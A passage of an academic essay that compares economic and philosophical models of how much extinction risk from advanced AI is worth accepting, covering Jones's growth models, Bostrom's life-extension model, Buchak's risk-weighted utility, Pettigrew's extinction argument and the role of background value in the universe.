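It is hard to know how safe humanity would be without advanced AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) suggests that humanity's expected lifespan is probably at least a few hundred thousand years if only natural risks count, and perhaps 10 to 100 times shorter with nuclear and biological weapons. If the expected lifespan were ten thousand years and the risk of extinction stayed constant, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years and almost no chance of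 surviving a million. A future counts as S only if people have greatly reduced this risk and can keep it low. The same requirement applies to L, since p has to be the chance that a good successor civilisation comes about and then lasts.

The formula with r overstates the damage from insecurity in one way, because a society that ends early may already have contained a lot of good. With x/(x + k) and S at 95 per cent of the ceiling, a human future that lasted only a tenth as long as planned would still have about 66 per cent of the maximum value. On a view with an early ceiling, little value is lost if a civilisation ends after securing most of its value, and some people will take this as a reason to reject the view.

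### Gambling on better lives

The same calculation works if L has better lives instead of more of them. Suppose S has a hundred billion people with a welfare of 100 each, and a handover would replace them with the same number of digital minds with a welfare of 10,000 each. If value is linear in welfare, p* is 0.01, so a 99 per cent chance of extinction would be acceptable. If the value of each life is x/(x + k) and k is 10, a human life has 91 per cent of the maximum value and a digital one has 99.9 per cent, so p* is 0.91. If k is 1,000, p* is 0.1.

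As with the successor crowd, this caution disappears if there are also more successors. With a thousand times as many digital minds and k at 10, p* falls from 0.91 to less than one in a thousand, because each additional mind still counts in full. Economic models of AI risk have this structure, which explains most of what is surprising about their results.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

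The economist Charles Jones worked out how large a risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates this with the utility functions that macroeconomists normally use; the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. If c is a person's consumption in a year, the utility of that year is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1.

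Being dead has a utility of 0, and the constant ū is included to make life better than death. The parameter γ, which economists also use as a measure of risk aversion, determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become, but when γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling.

Jones sets ū using evidence about how much people value their own lives. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's consumption of $40,000. If average consumption is 1 unit, this makes ū equal to 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3. The average American therefore already has 86 per cent (6/7) of the highest possible utility in the first case and 92 per cent in the second. Jones's method estimates how far up the curve people are, an estimate missing from the argument about S and L.

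In his simpler model, society chooses how many years, T, to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but has an annual chance δ of ending the world. To keep the mathematics easy, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount for ever. Expected utility is proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where the first term is the chance of surviving and c₀ is present consumption. Running the AI slightly longer loses δ × u(c) in expectation and gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The best stopping point is where the two are equal:

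u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is now 6, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from each extra dollar. Jones assumes growth of 10 per cent a year, which is deliberately generous to AI, and tries annual risks of 1 and 2 per cent, which he says are made up for illustration. At 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

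| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that the model implies running the AI until consumption has increased 55-fold, despite a 1-in-3 chance of human extinction. With γ = 2, the value of life rises faster, and society should stop after consumption has increased by 57 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the growth rate divided by the risk (g/δ) is 5, which is below today's value of a year of life, so society should never turn the AI on, whichever γ it uses. With log utility, doubling the assumed annual risk from 1 to 2 per cent therefore cuts the recommended time running the AI from 40 years to zero. I would not rely on the simple model for much more than showing how sensitive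 the result is to the assumed risk.

### One-time risks and infinite growth

Jones's second model is closer to the choice between S and L. The world faces a single chance of extinction when it adopts AI, and if it survives, it grows faster for ever. Welfare, U, is the sum of everyone's utility over time, with later years discounted. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

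This is 1 − p*, with U in place of v. Jones assumes that, without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, either growth rises to 10 per cent or a singularity makes consumption infinite at once. He also considers cases where AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest acceptable risk in each case.

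| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If utility has no ceiling, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones calls unappealing. If utility has a ceiling, the value of a singularity is surprisingly small. At γ = 2, the average American's utility is 1/7 below the ceiling, so higher consumption could add at most 1/7 of the maximum utility. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent would gradually close that gap anyway, which at Jones's discount rate halves what the singularity adds, to 1/14, or 7.1 per cent. At γ = 3, the gap is 1/13 and ordinary growth removes two thirds of the gain, leaving 1/39, or 2.6 per cent.

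Poorer people have more to gain from higher consumption, and Jones points out that they would be more willing than richer people to gamble their lives for much higher living standards. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has 5/7 of the maximum utility. If her only alternative were to stay at that level for ever, she should accept up to a 29 per cent risk of death for infinite consumption, twice the risk the average American should accept. Anyone who uses the argument for S has to say whose life is typical of it, because a "secure human future" in which most people remained poor would be a much weaker reason to refuse a gamble.

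The columns with longer lives show that bounded utility does little to discourage a gamble on more life. Jones explains that lower mortality is in the same units as extinction risk. The bounded utility function limits the value of extra consumption, but years of life simply add up. If the same number of people are born each year, doubling life expectancy doubles the population, and a utilitarian who does not discount the future would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction to achieve that.

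Discounting the future less sharpens this contrast. If AI raises consumption but does not lengthen lives, a lower discount rate makes people more cautious, because they put more weight on the future they could lose, while the gain from consumption is still limited. When Jones lowers the rate almost as far as his model permits, the acceptable risk for a singularity falls to 3.1 per cent at γ = 2 and 0.9 per cent at γ = 3. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent in both cases.

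### What Jones's model leaves out

Jones's model measures the value of AI mainly by the consumption of a human population whose size does not depend on its wealth. It leaves out successor civilisations and other galaxies. At his usual discount rate, about 63 per cent of the weight falls on the first fifty years, so the result largely reflects the interests of people alive now or soon to be born. His thresholds of 2 to 7 per cent are therefore not estimates of the acceptable risk in a gamble on L.

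Welfare in Jones's model is proportional to the number of people, so if a singularity also multiplied the population by some factor, p* would be divided by that factor. At γ = 2, the singularity alone gives p* = 0.93. If it also doubled the population, p* would be 0.46. If it multiplied the population by 20 billion, p* would be 5 × 10⁻¹¹, practically the same as on the total view. Someone who cites Jones in support of keeping S therefore also needs to claim that extra lives lose value in the way extra consumption does, and his model does not contain that claim.

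Jones notes that his model also omits work on safety, which could reduce the risk, and that it may be best to delay until it does. The model also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. Many people think extinction is worse, and if they are right, the acceptable risks should be lower.

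### Later models

Growiec and Prettner extend Jones's approach to several ways an AI takeover could go wrong, including an AI's goals starting out right and changing later. They ask how much risk a benevolent planner should accept for growth of 30 per cent a year, compared with 1.75 per cent without a takeover. With a 3 per cent discount rate, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 45 per cent with log utility, 0.28 per cent when the curvature parameter θ is 1.5, and about 0.001 per cent when θ is 2. When θ is 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certainty.

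The acceptable risk in their bounded cases is far lower than in Jones's, even though AI brings much faster growth in their model. The main reason seems to be how far above subsistence they put present consumption. They set utility to zero at subsistence, and their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times higher. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that would put subsistence at less than a dollar a year. At θ = 1.5, that ratio also implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's calibration. If I use Jones's figure and keep the rest of their model the same, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent.

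Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic preferences would avoid building such an AI unless it were almost completely safe. They test many growth and discount rates and describe the conclusion as robust, but I do not think it survives this change of starting point. A 16 per cent limit would rule out some of the risks they quote from the heads of AI companies, which range from 10 to 25 per cent, but would permit others. As with k, the answer depends more on how close present life is to the ceiling than on the existence of a ceiling.

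They also consider an AI that certainly causes extinction, but only after some time. At θ = 1.5, even their cautious planner accepts this as long as humanity has at least 196 years left, because at a 3 per cent discount rate all the years after the 196th have only 0.28 per cent of the total weight, the same as the immediate risk that the planner would accept. Anyone who cares about the long future will therefore reject the discount rate before arguing about θ.

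A planner who would accept the gamble may still have strong reasons to invest in safety first. With log utility, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45 per cent chance of extinction if there were no other way to get the growth. But if spending could remove a 10 per cent chance of extinction, the same planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption in every future year to remove it. Under log utility, cutting consumption to an eighth lowers utility by about 2.1 units, however high consumption is. Because growth is so rapid, the average year has about 21 units of utility, so a 10 per cent chance of losing them is an equally large expected loss.

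*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) avoids choosing a value function and instead models a regulator who limits both the monthly danger from AI and the delay to its development. In one scenario, doing safety research first cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent at full speed to 8 per cent, but loses 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. Gan does not convert the risk and the lost value into a common unit, so people with different value functions can use both figures, but they still have to decide whether 8 per cent is low enough. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects more broadly to models like Jones's, on the grounds that an objective consisting only of consumption, aggregate utility or survival leaves out much of what a good life after advanced AI would contain.

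### Bostrom's model of longer lives

Jones found that longer lives could justify large risks, and Bostrom builds a model around them. He considers only people who are already alive and asks how they could maximise their own life expectancy. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. They gain from launching it immediately if

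x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀),

where x is the chance that everyone dies, m₀ and m₁ are annual mortality before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. The fraction is p* again, as the ratio of quality-adjusted life expectancy without AI to life expectancy with it. If quality stays the same, p* is 40/1,400, or just under 3 per cent, so people should accept a risk of up to 97 per cent. If the gain were only 20 years, they should accept 33 per cent.

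Bostrom recognises that most people probably value additional years less as their lives get longer. Few would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He therefore adds a concave function with a curvature of 0.26, a typical figure from health economics, and finds that it makes his recommendations only somewhat more cautious, because a curvature below 1 leaves value unbounded. In the simple comparison between 40 and 1,400 years, it would lower the acceptable risk from 97 per cent to about 93 per cent. A bounded function that reaches half its ceiling at 10 years would lower it to 19 per cent.

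He also discusses the "full cup" stance, on which dying before about seventy is bad but living much beyond seventy is not significantly better. He says this would make the best time to launch superintelligence significantly later, since young people can already expect a nearly full cup and would be risking it for little gain. But he thinks much of the stance's appeal comes from the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often come with old age now. If people could be young and healthy at 300, with their friends and families still alive, he sees no reason why the extra years should stop being valuable. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

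His objection also has force against early ceilings on the value of civilisations. Someone who thinks a hundred billion people in one solar system are nearly enough may be picturing the next hundred billion as more of the same, just as someone who thinks seventy years are enough may be picturing the extra years in a nursing home. The parallel is imperfect, because a person who dies at seventy loses years she would have enjoyed, while a society that stays small deprives no existing person of anything. A defender of S can therefore reject a ceiling on the value of a longer life and still accept one on the value of more lives, if she can explain why new people should count for less when existing people's extra years do not.

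## Checking whether the caution comes from value or from risk attitude

The break-even probabilities so far all come from the shape of v, and a concave v can describe two kinds of person. The philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* illustrates them with Alice and Bob, who would both rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy. Bob would get as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk getting nothing.

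People who defend S by appealing to diminishing value have to think, like Alice, that the extra good in L adds little value. They can then refuse the gamble and still maximise expected value. Someone like Bob may refuse it even though he believes L would be billions of times better than S, but he has to defend his decision differently.

### Three explanations of one choice

Suppose a woman is indifferent between 1 unit of good for certain and an even chance of 4 units or nothing. The gamble gives 2 units on average, so she is being cautious.

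Perhaps she thinks that each extra unit of good adds less value. If x units of good have a value of √x, 4 units are only twice as good as 1, and the gamble has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 = 1. She is then risk-neutral about value.

Or she may believe that goodness is linear in units, so that 4 units are four times as good as 1, but rank gambles by the expected square root of their goodness. The arithmetic is the same, but the square root now represents her risk attitude, which is how she treats uncertainty about goodness.

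She could also keep goodness linear and change the weights that she gives to probabilities. Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, works this way. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. If x₁ is the worst outcome and xₙ the best, a gamble scores

u(x₁) + r(p₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

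where u is the utility of an outcome, p₂ is the chance of getting x₂ or better, and so on. The function r turns probabilities into weights, rising from 0 for an impossible outcome to 1 for a certain one. If r(p) = p, the score is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50 per cent chance gets a weight of only 25 per cent, so the woman's gamble scores 0.25 × 4 = 1, and she is indifferent again.

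### Two changes that separate the rules

Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is impossible, in which case humanity gets its 1 unit whatever anyone decides. People have to choose now between keeping 1 and gambling on 4, although the choice matters only if AI is possible. Refusing still gives 1 for certain. Accepting gives a 25 per cent chance of 4, a 50 per cent chance of 1 and a 25 per cent chance of nothing.

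Someone who values outcomes by their square root is still indifferent, because the gamble's expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. Someone who weights probabilities by p² considers the gamble as a whole, which gives her a 75 per cent chance of at least 1 unit and a 25 per cent chance of 3 more. Its score is 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75, which is less than 1, so she refuses.

Adding 12 units of background value to every outcome in the original choice makes it a choice between 13 for certain and an even chance of 16 or 12. The square root curve is flatter at these values, so the possible gain from 13 to 16 counts for more relative to the possible loss from 13 to 12, and anyone who uses the square root now accepts the gamble. The person who weights probabilities scores the gamble at 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 13 and stays indifferent, because her rule depends only on the differences between outcomes.

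| Choice | Square root, as value or as risk attitude | Linear value, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 1, or an even chance of 4 or 0 | 1 against 1: indifferent | 1 against 1: indifferent |
| The same, but with a 50% chance of getting 1 regardless | 1 against 1: indifferent | 1 against 0.75: refuses |
| 13, or an even chance of 16 or 12 | 3.61 against 3.73: accepts | 13 against 13: indifferent |

The background test does not always distinguish diminishing value from risk attitude. A person whose value function is 1 − e^(−x/k), with k at about 1.64, is also indifferent between 1 and an even chance of 4. Adding 12 to every outcome shrinks all the differences in value by the same factor, so she remains indifferent, just like the person who weights probabilities. Her reaction to background value therefore shows the shape of her curve, and only the test with the 50 per cent chance of getting 1 regardless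 shows whether she maximises an expectation.

Many people fail that kind of test. In two choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised, most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. But they also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to the three prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility. Buchak thinks these people reason sensibly about the gamble as a whole, and she developed her rule partly to accommodate them.

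The drawback is that a person can plan to do one thing and then prefer another when the time comes. Suppose the prize in the AI example is 5 instead of 4. Before knowing whether AI is possible, the person who weights probabilities by p² scores the gamble at 0.81 and plans to refuse it. Once she learns that AI is possible, she scores it at 1.25 and wants to accept. If she foresees this, she has a reason to commit in advance to refusing, even though she will later think accepting is correct.

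### How much caution probability weighting can justify

In the simplest choice between S and L, where failure leaves nothing, a person with linear value and r(p) = pⁿ is indifferent when pⁿ × L = S. Her break-even probability is therefore

p* = (S/L)^(1/n).

With n = 2, the threshold is exactly the same as for square-root value, so she should still risk S for a 1-in-140,000 chance of L. She would need n to be about 225 to refuse a handover with a 10 per cent chance of failing.

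Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can see 49 new species for certain at one nature reserve, or go to another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. An exponent of 1.03 is enough to make her choose the 49. An exponent of 225 is so extreme that she would rather see 11 species for certain than have a 99 per cent chance of seeing 100.

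Someone who weights probabilities but puts no upper limit on value cannot always prefer S to a gamble between L and nothing. If the weighting function r gives every positive probability a positive weight, a large enough L will make the gamble better than S.

### Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction

Probability weighting has a much greater effect when a gamble could end in something worse than nothing. Pettigrew shows this for a total hedonist, who values a future by its total pleasure minus its total pain. Pettigrew assumes four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life.

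| Future | Value | Probability at present |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99 in 100 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can support the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or the Quiet End Foundation, which raises it by the same amount through a painless end to humanity. The probabilities of the other outcomes change in proportion. The Happy Future Fund has by far the highest expected value, since a donation to it adds about a billion happy years.

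With r(p) = p^1.5, the ranking reverses. The best outcome gets a weight of (1/100,000)^1.5, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, while the worst gets about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one but has only a fifth of its weight, and the mediocre future adds too little to make up the difference. Humanity's survival therefore counts as a bad bet, and the donor should support the Quiet End Foundation. On these figures the reversal begins at an exponent of about 1.4. That is moderate caution, since with an exponent of 1.5 Sheila would value an even chance of 100 species about as much as 35 for certain.

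Pettigrew finds that changing the initial probability of extinction makes no difference. Counting animals and artificial minds widens the gap, because more beings would suffer in the miserable future and more would flourish in the happy one. But a donor with an exponent of 1.5 would go back to supporting survival if art, science and other goods besides pleasure made the happy future more than about two and a half times as good. The ranking can also change if donors can improve the quality of whatever future comes. Pettigrew does not conclude that people should hasten extinction. He says many will take the result as a refutation of total hedonism or of consequentialism, and he remains agnostic.

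The argument threatens S less than it first appears to. With an exponent of 1.5, a human future that will either contain S units of good or be equally bad is better than nothing as long as the chance of the good version is above 63 per cent. Pettigrew's survivors do badly because they have only a 1-in-100,000 chance of a splendid future, and most of their other prospects are worth very little by comparison. People who hope that a long shot will produce L are in much the same position as his donor, but people who already have a secure and happy society are not.

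### Gambles that cannot tell Alice from Bob

Someone who thinks goodness is the square root of x always makes the same choices between gambles over x as someone who thinks goodness is linear in x but maximises the expectation of its square root. The same is true for any other curve. Both people maximise the expectation of the same function v, and they disagree only about what v represents.

In *Welfare vs. Utility*, Dietrich (2026) examines this ambiguity for personal welfare. He treats the utility function that economists infer from a person's choices as a mixture of her welfare and her attitude to risk in welfare. The same concave utility function then has at least four explanations. She may dislike risk but gain the same welfare from each extra unit of wealth, or she may be neutral about risk but gain less welfare from each extra unit. She may also have milder forms of both risk aversion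 and diminishing welfare gains. Finally, she may gain more welfare from each extra unit but dislike risk so strongly that she still refuses gambles.

All four have counterparts in the choice between S and L. Take v(x) = x/(x + k), where k is a quarter of S and L is 20 billion times S. Every person in the next table refuses the gamble when its chance of success is below 80 per cent.

| What she thinks x units of good are worth | Her attitude to risk in goodness | How good she thinks L is |
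|---|---|---|
| x/(x + k) | neutral | 1.25 times as good as S |
| ln(1 + x/k) | mildly averse | about 16 times |
| x | strongly averse | 20 billion times |
| x² | even more averse | 4 × 10²⁰ times |

In the second row, goodness has no upper limit, and the person ranks gambles by the expectation of 1 − e^(−g), where g is the goodness of an outcome. If g is ln(1 + x/k), then 1 − e^(−g) equals x/(x + k). If g is x/k, it equals 1 − e^(−x/k). Both bounded functions in the earlier calculations therefore fit people who think that goodness grows without limit and who dislike risk.

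Dietrich narrows the possibilities by assuming that a person's attitude to risk in welfare is constant. If an even chance of 1 or 2 units of welfare is as good to her as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as 2.4. Under this assumption, her attitude must be neutral or have an exponential form like 1 − e^(−g). This rules out linear goodness for someone whose choices fit x/(x + k), though goodness could still rise logarithmically. Linear goodness remains possible if her choices fit 1 − e^(−x/k).

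Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, derive the same form in a different way. They measure the value of money by how much of an imagined second good a person would give up for it when nothing is uncertain. They also require that the amount of the second good she has should not affect how she ranks gambles over money. Her utility function must then combine the riskless value of money with either a neutral or an exponential attitude to "pure risk". So two people who both maximise expected utility can value wealth identically and still accept different gambles.

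In Jones's model of AI and economic growth, the single parameter γ sets both how quickly the value of extra consumption diminishes and how averse the planner is to risk. Setting γ = 2 gives a far more cautious answer than log utility. A planner who values consumption c at g = ln c, and has the exponential risk attitude 1 − e^(−g), ranks gambles by 1 − 1/c, which is the curve for γ = 2. So her greater caution need not mean that rich people get almost nothing from further consumption. An economist who estimates γ from how people invest or buy insurance cannot tell diminishing value from risk attitude.

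Moorhouse and MacAskill remove the ambiguity by defining value through gambles. On their scale, everyone in the table above has the same bounded value function, including the person who thinks L contains 20 billion times as much goodness as S. This is a consistent way to use the word "value", but it weakens the claim that value levels off, because a dislike of risk is enough to make the claim true.

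A person who weights probabilities will not fit such a scale. If she uses r(p) = p² and compares gambles that could end in nothing, her choices imply that 4 units are twice as good as 1, as on a square-root scale. If the worst outcome is 12, her choices imply that 13 is halfway between 12 and 16, but on a square-root scale it is less than halfway. The values inferred from her choices therefore depend on which gambles an interviewer uses.

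### Bernoulli's hypothesis

Whether Alice and Bob really disagree depends on how the goodness of outcomes relates to the goodness of gambles. Bernoulli's hypothesis is the claim that one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected goodness is greater. Dietrich explains that the philosopher John Broome uses this name because Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people should maximise their expected welfare rather than their expected wealth. If the hypothesis is true, no separate risk attitude affects which prospect is better, so Bob cannot consistently say both that L is 20 billion times as good as S and that a 79 per cent chance of L is worse than S for certain.

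The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised the best-known objection in a debate with John Harsanyi, who identified a person's welfare with the utility function that describes her choices under risk. Someone with suitably consistent preferences acts as if she maximises the expectation of some function u, but √u or u² would rank sure outcomes in the same order as u. Sen and Weymark saw no reason why the function that predicts her choices under risk should also measure how much better one outcome is than another.

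Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that the word "well-being" probably had no precise scale before decision theory, so there was none that the utility function could fail to match. She gives the analogy of someone who asks whether a cubic package "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the face area or volume, and ordinary usage of "big" does not settle which meaning is right. Harsanyi was therefore entitled to choose a scale based on gambles, as long as he presented it as a way to make a vague word precise. Greaves also quotes Broome's doubt that people have a clear intuitive concept of how much better one thing is than another.

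Greaves's reply concerns how well a life goes for one person, and it applies less neatly to whole futures. Nobody has much intuitive grasp of how much better a populated galaxy is than a populated solar system, which supports using preferences between gambles to set the scale of value. But futures have an obvious rival scale, the number of equally good lives in them, which the total view uses. Someone who sets the scale by gambles can describe her caution as a belief about value, but that description doesn't give anyone a reason to be cautious.

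The word "utility" makes it easy to confuse diminishing value with aversion to risk. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome complains that economists use the word ambiguously and that using it to mean goodness leads to mistakes. A typical mistake would be to see people refuse gambles, infer that their utility is concave, and conclude that additional good is worth less and less.

### Risk attitudes as desires

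Buchak thinks the risk function describes how a person organises the pursuit of her aims when she cannot be sure of achieving them, and that it represents neither a belief nor a desire. Stefánsson and Bradley, in *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), agree that risk attitudes are distinct from how people value quantities of goods. They repeat Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who owns one copy of a beloved book and turns down an even chance of having three copies or none. An analyst infers that he is risk-averse, but the gambler replies that he has trained himself to be risk-neutral and that a second and third copy are almost worthless to him.

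Some philosophers argue that a risk attitude is a kind of desire. A person who dislikes risk wants good things spread evenly across the ways the world could turn out, and may hedge to bring that about. In their theory, people value chances as well as outcomes. A person can value money linearly and still refuse a fair bet on $100, because she values a half chance of $100 less than half as much as $100 itself. Her attitude can also vary from one good to another, just as a gambler might maximise his expected winnings in a casino but take no risks with his health. So a person's behaviour with money is weak evidence about how she would, or should, treat risks to civilisation.

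On this account, a dislike of gambling with humanity's survival can be part of what someone values. Suppose a handover has a 40 per cent chance of killing everyone, but it succeeds. Orthodox theorists assume that the earlier chance of disaster no longer matters after it succeeds. Stefánsson and Bradley think a rational person may still care about it. She could then refuse the handover because she objects to exposing everyone to that chance, without claiming that value has a ceiling.

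They also point out a kind of caution that Buchak's rule leaves out. Most people are as confident of heads with a coin they know is fair as with a coin that has either two heads or two tails, when they don't know which, but they will pay more to bet on the fair coin. Buchak's rule gives both bets the same score because they have the same prizes and probabilities. The chance that an AI handover will go well is more like the chance of heads with the second coin. Someone who would accept a handover with a known 90 per cent chance of success, but refuse one that experts merely estimate at 90 per cent, is reacting to the poor quality of the evidence, and neither v nor r describes that reaction.

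### Evidence that involves no risk

Alice and Bob choose alike between gambles, so finding out which of them is right requires comparing sure outcomes. Beckstead's two colonies provide one such comparison. If most people are right that the last planet matters less to the older civilisation, their judgement supports Alice. If Beckstead is right that this judgement results from a bias towards proportions, Alice loses some of her evidence. That doesn't count against Bob, who already thinks both planets are equally valuable.

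The yardstick that Alaoui and Penta describe suggests another method. We can ask how much it would be right to give up to add a billion happy lives to a small future, and how much to add them to a vast one. If the right sacrifice is smaller for the vast future, goodness is concave. The sacrifice has to be something outside x, such as breaking a solemn promise. Headaches would not work if v applies to total welfare, because they would also count for less in a vast future, and the rate of exchange between headaches and lives would stay the same.

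Human self-determination, which Teslo defends, could play this role. Suppose L were certain to succeed, but people would have to give up governing themselves. With the curve in the table above, Alice thinks L is 1.25 times as good as S, so a fairly modest attachment to self-government could justify keeping S. If Bob thinks goodness is linear, he thinks L is 20 billion times as good as S. To justify keeping S, he would need self-government to be worth an astronomical amount, or a moral rule against surrendering it whatever the benefits. So their disagreement does affect what they should do once something besides the amount of good is at stake.

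A person can also check her own caution by looking at small gambles. Buchak discusses a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who maximise the expectation of a concave function of wealth. If, at every level of wealth, such a person would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum.

The theorem holds for lives as well as dollars. Suppose someone would refuse, at every population size, a 50/50 gamble between losing 100 million happy lives and gaining 110 million. If the shape of v explains her refusal, she must also refuse a 50/50 gamble between losing a billion lives and gaining any number. If she finds the first refusal sensible but the second absurd, then a concave v does not explain her caution, and she should not use the first refusal as evidence that v has a ceiling.

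### Whose risk attitude counts

Many of the objections to diminishing value do not apply to Bob. He can agree that every additional happy person matters as much as the first. If his attitude to risk is constant, the good in distant civilisations will not change his choices, though it may change Alice's. But he has to explain why his attitude to risk should guide a handover that would affect everyone, when reasonable people differ in their attitudes to risk. Alice avoids this question because her v is a claim about which futures are better, which is true or false for everyone.

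Pettigrew gives the example of eight roped climbers whose leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous pitch where a fall would badly injure everyone. All eight agree on the odds and on how good each outcome would be, but three would rather descend and five would rather continue. Pettigrew thinks the leader should descend, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious when someone could be harmed. Buchak had proposed a stricter principle, that anyone who does not know another person's risk attitude should choose for them as if it were the most cautious reasonable one. Pettigrew finds this too strong. He argues that it is reasonable to be so cautious that one opposes nuclear power, but that policymakers may still build the power stations if the great majority think the benefits outweigh the dangers.

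Anyone who wants to hand the world over to AI is in the leader's position, and Bob can argue that she may not impose her own boldness on everybody else. How far this protects S depends on how she combines people's attitudes. Pettigrew suggests taking a weighted average of their risk functions, with larger weights for the cautious. Suppose the cautious get 90 per cent of the weight and people who are neutral about risk get 10 per cent. The averaged function then gives a chance p a weight of at least p/10, however timid the cautious are. If value is linear and L is worth 20 billion times as much as S, the group should accept the gamble at odds of 1 in 2 billion. The climbers' leader reaches a cautious verdict because the summit is only moderately better than going home. When the prize is as large as L, averaging lets a small bold minority decide for everyone, so Bob needs either a rule closer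 to Buchak's or a limit on how much the prize can count.

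## Counting the value that exists elsewhere in the universe

Nearly every break-even probability so far is based on the assumption that a failed handover leaves a total of zero. That is right if v applies only to humanity's future. If v applies to everything that ever exists, the total also includes the background value B, from past lives and distant civilisations, whether we choose S or L.

Keeping S then gives a total of B + S, a successful handover gives B + L, and a failed one leaves B. The gamble is exactly as good as S when p times the value that L would add equals the value that S would add, so

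p* = [v(B + S) − v(B)] / [v(B + L) − v(B)].

With v = x/(x + k), S adds a value of kS / ((B + k)(B + S + k)). The expression for L has the same form, and dividing one by the other cancels k and (B + k):

p* = S(B + L + k) / (L(B + S + k)).

The table shows how the threshold changes with B when k = S = 1 and L is 20 billion.

| Background B, as a multiple of S | p* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
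| 8 | 0.10 |
| 98 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The last figure is the one in 20 billion that the total view gives, so the caution has vanished. Most of it has gone long before B gets that large. While L is much bigger than everything else, the formula is roughly

p* = S / (B + S + k),

which means that adding to B has the same effect as raising k. Choosing a very low k cannot make up for a large B, because p* is never much higher than S / (B + S), the share of all the good in the universe that S would make up. To refuse a handover with a 10 per cent chance of failing, a person needs B and k together to be no more than a ninth of S.

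### How much good there is already

If x is total welfare, Earth's own past adds little to B. About 10¹¹ people have ever been born. A common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people, each living for a century, would contain 10¹⁵ lives if it lasted a million years. B would then be a ten-thousandth of S even if every past life had been excellent. Animals vastly outnumber people, but Tarsney and Thomas suggest in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2024) that animals' average lifetime welfare is probably close to zero and may well be negative, since so many die young.

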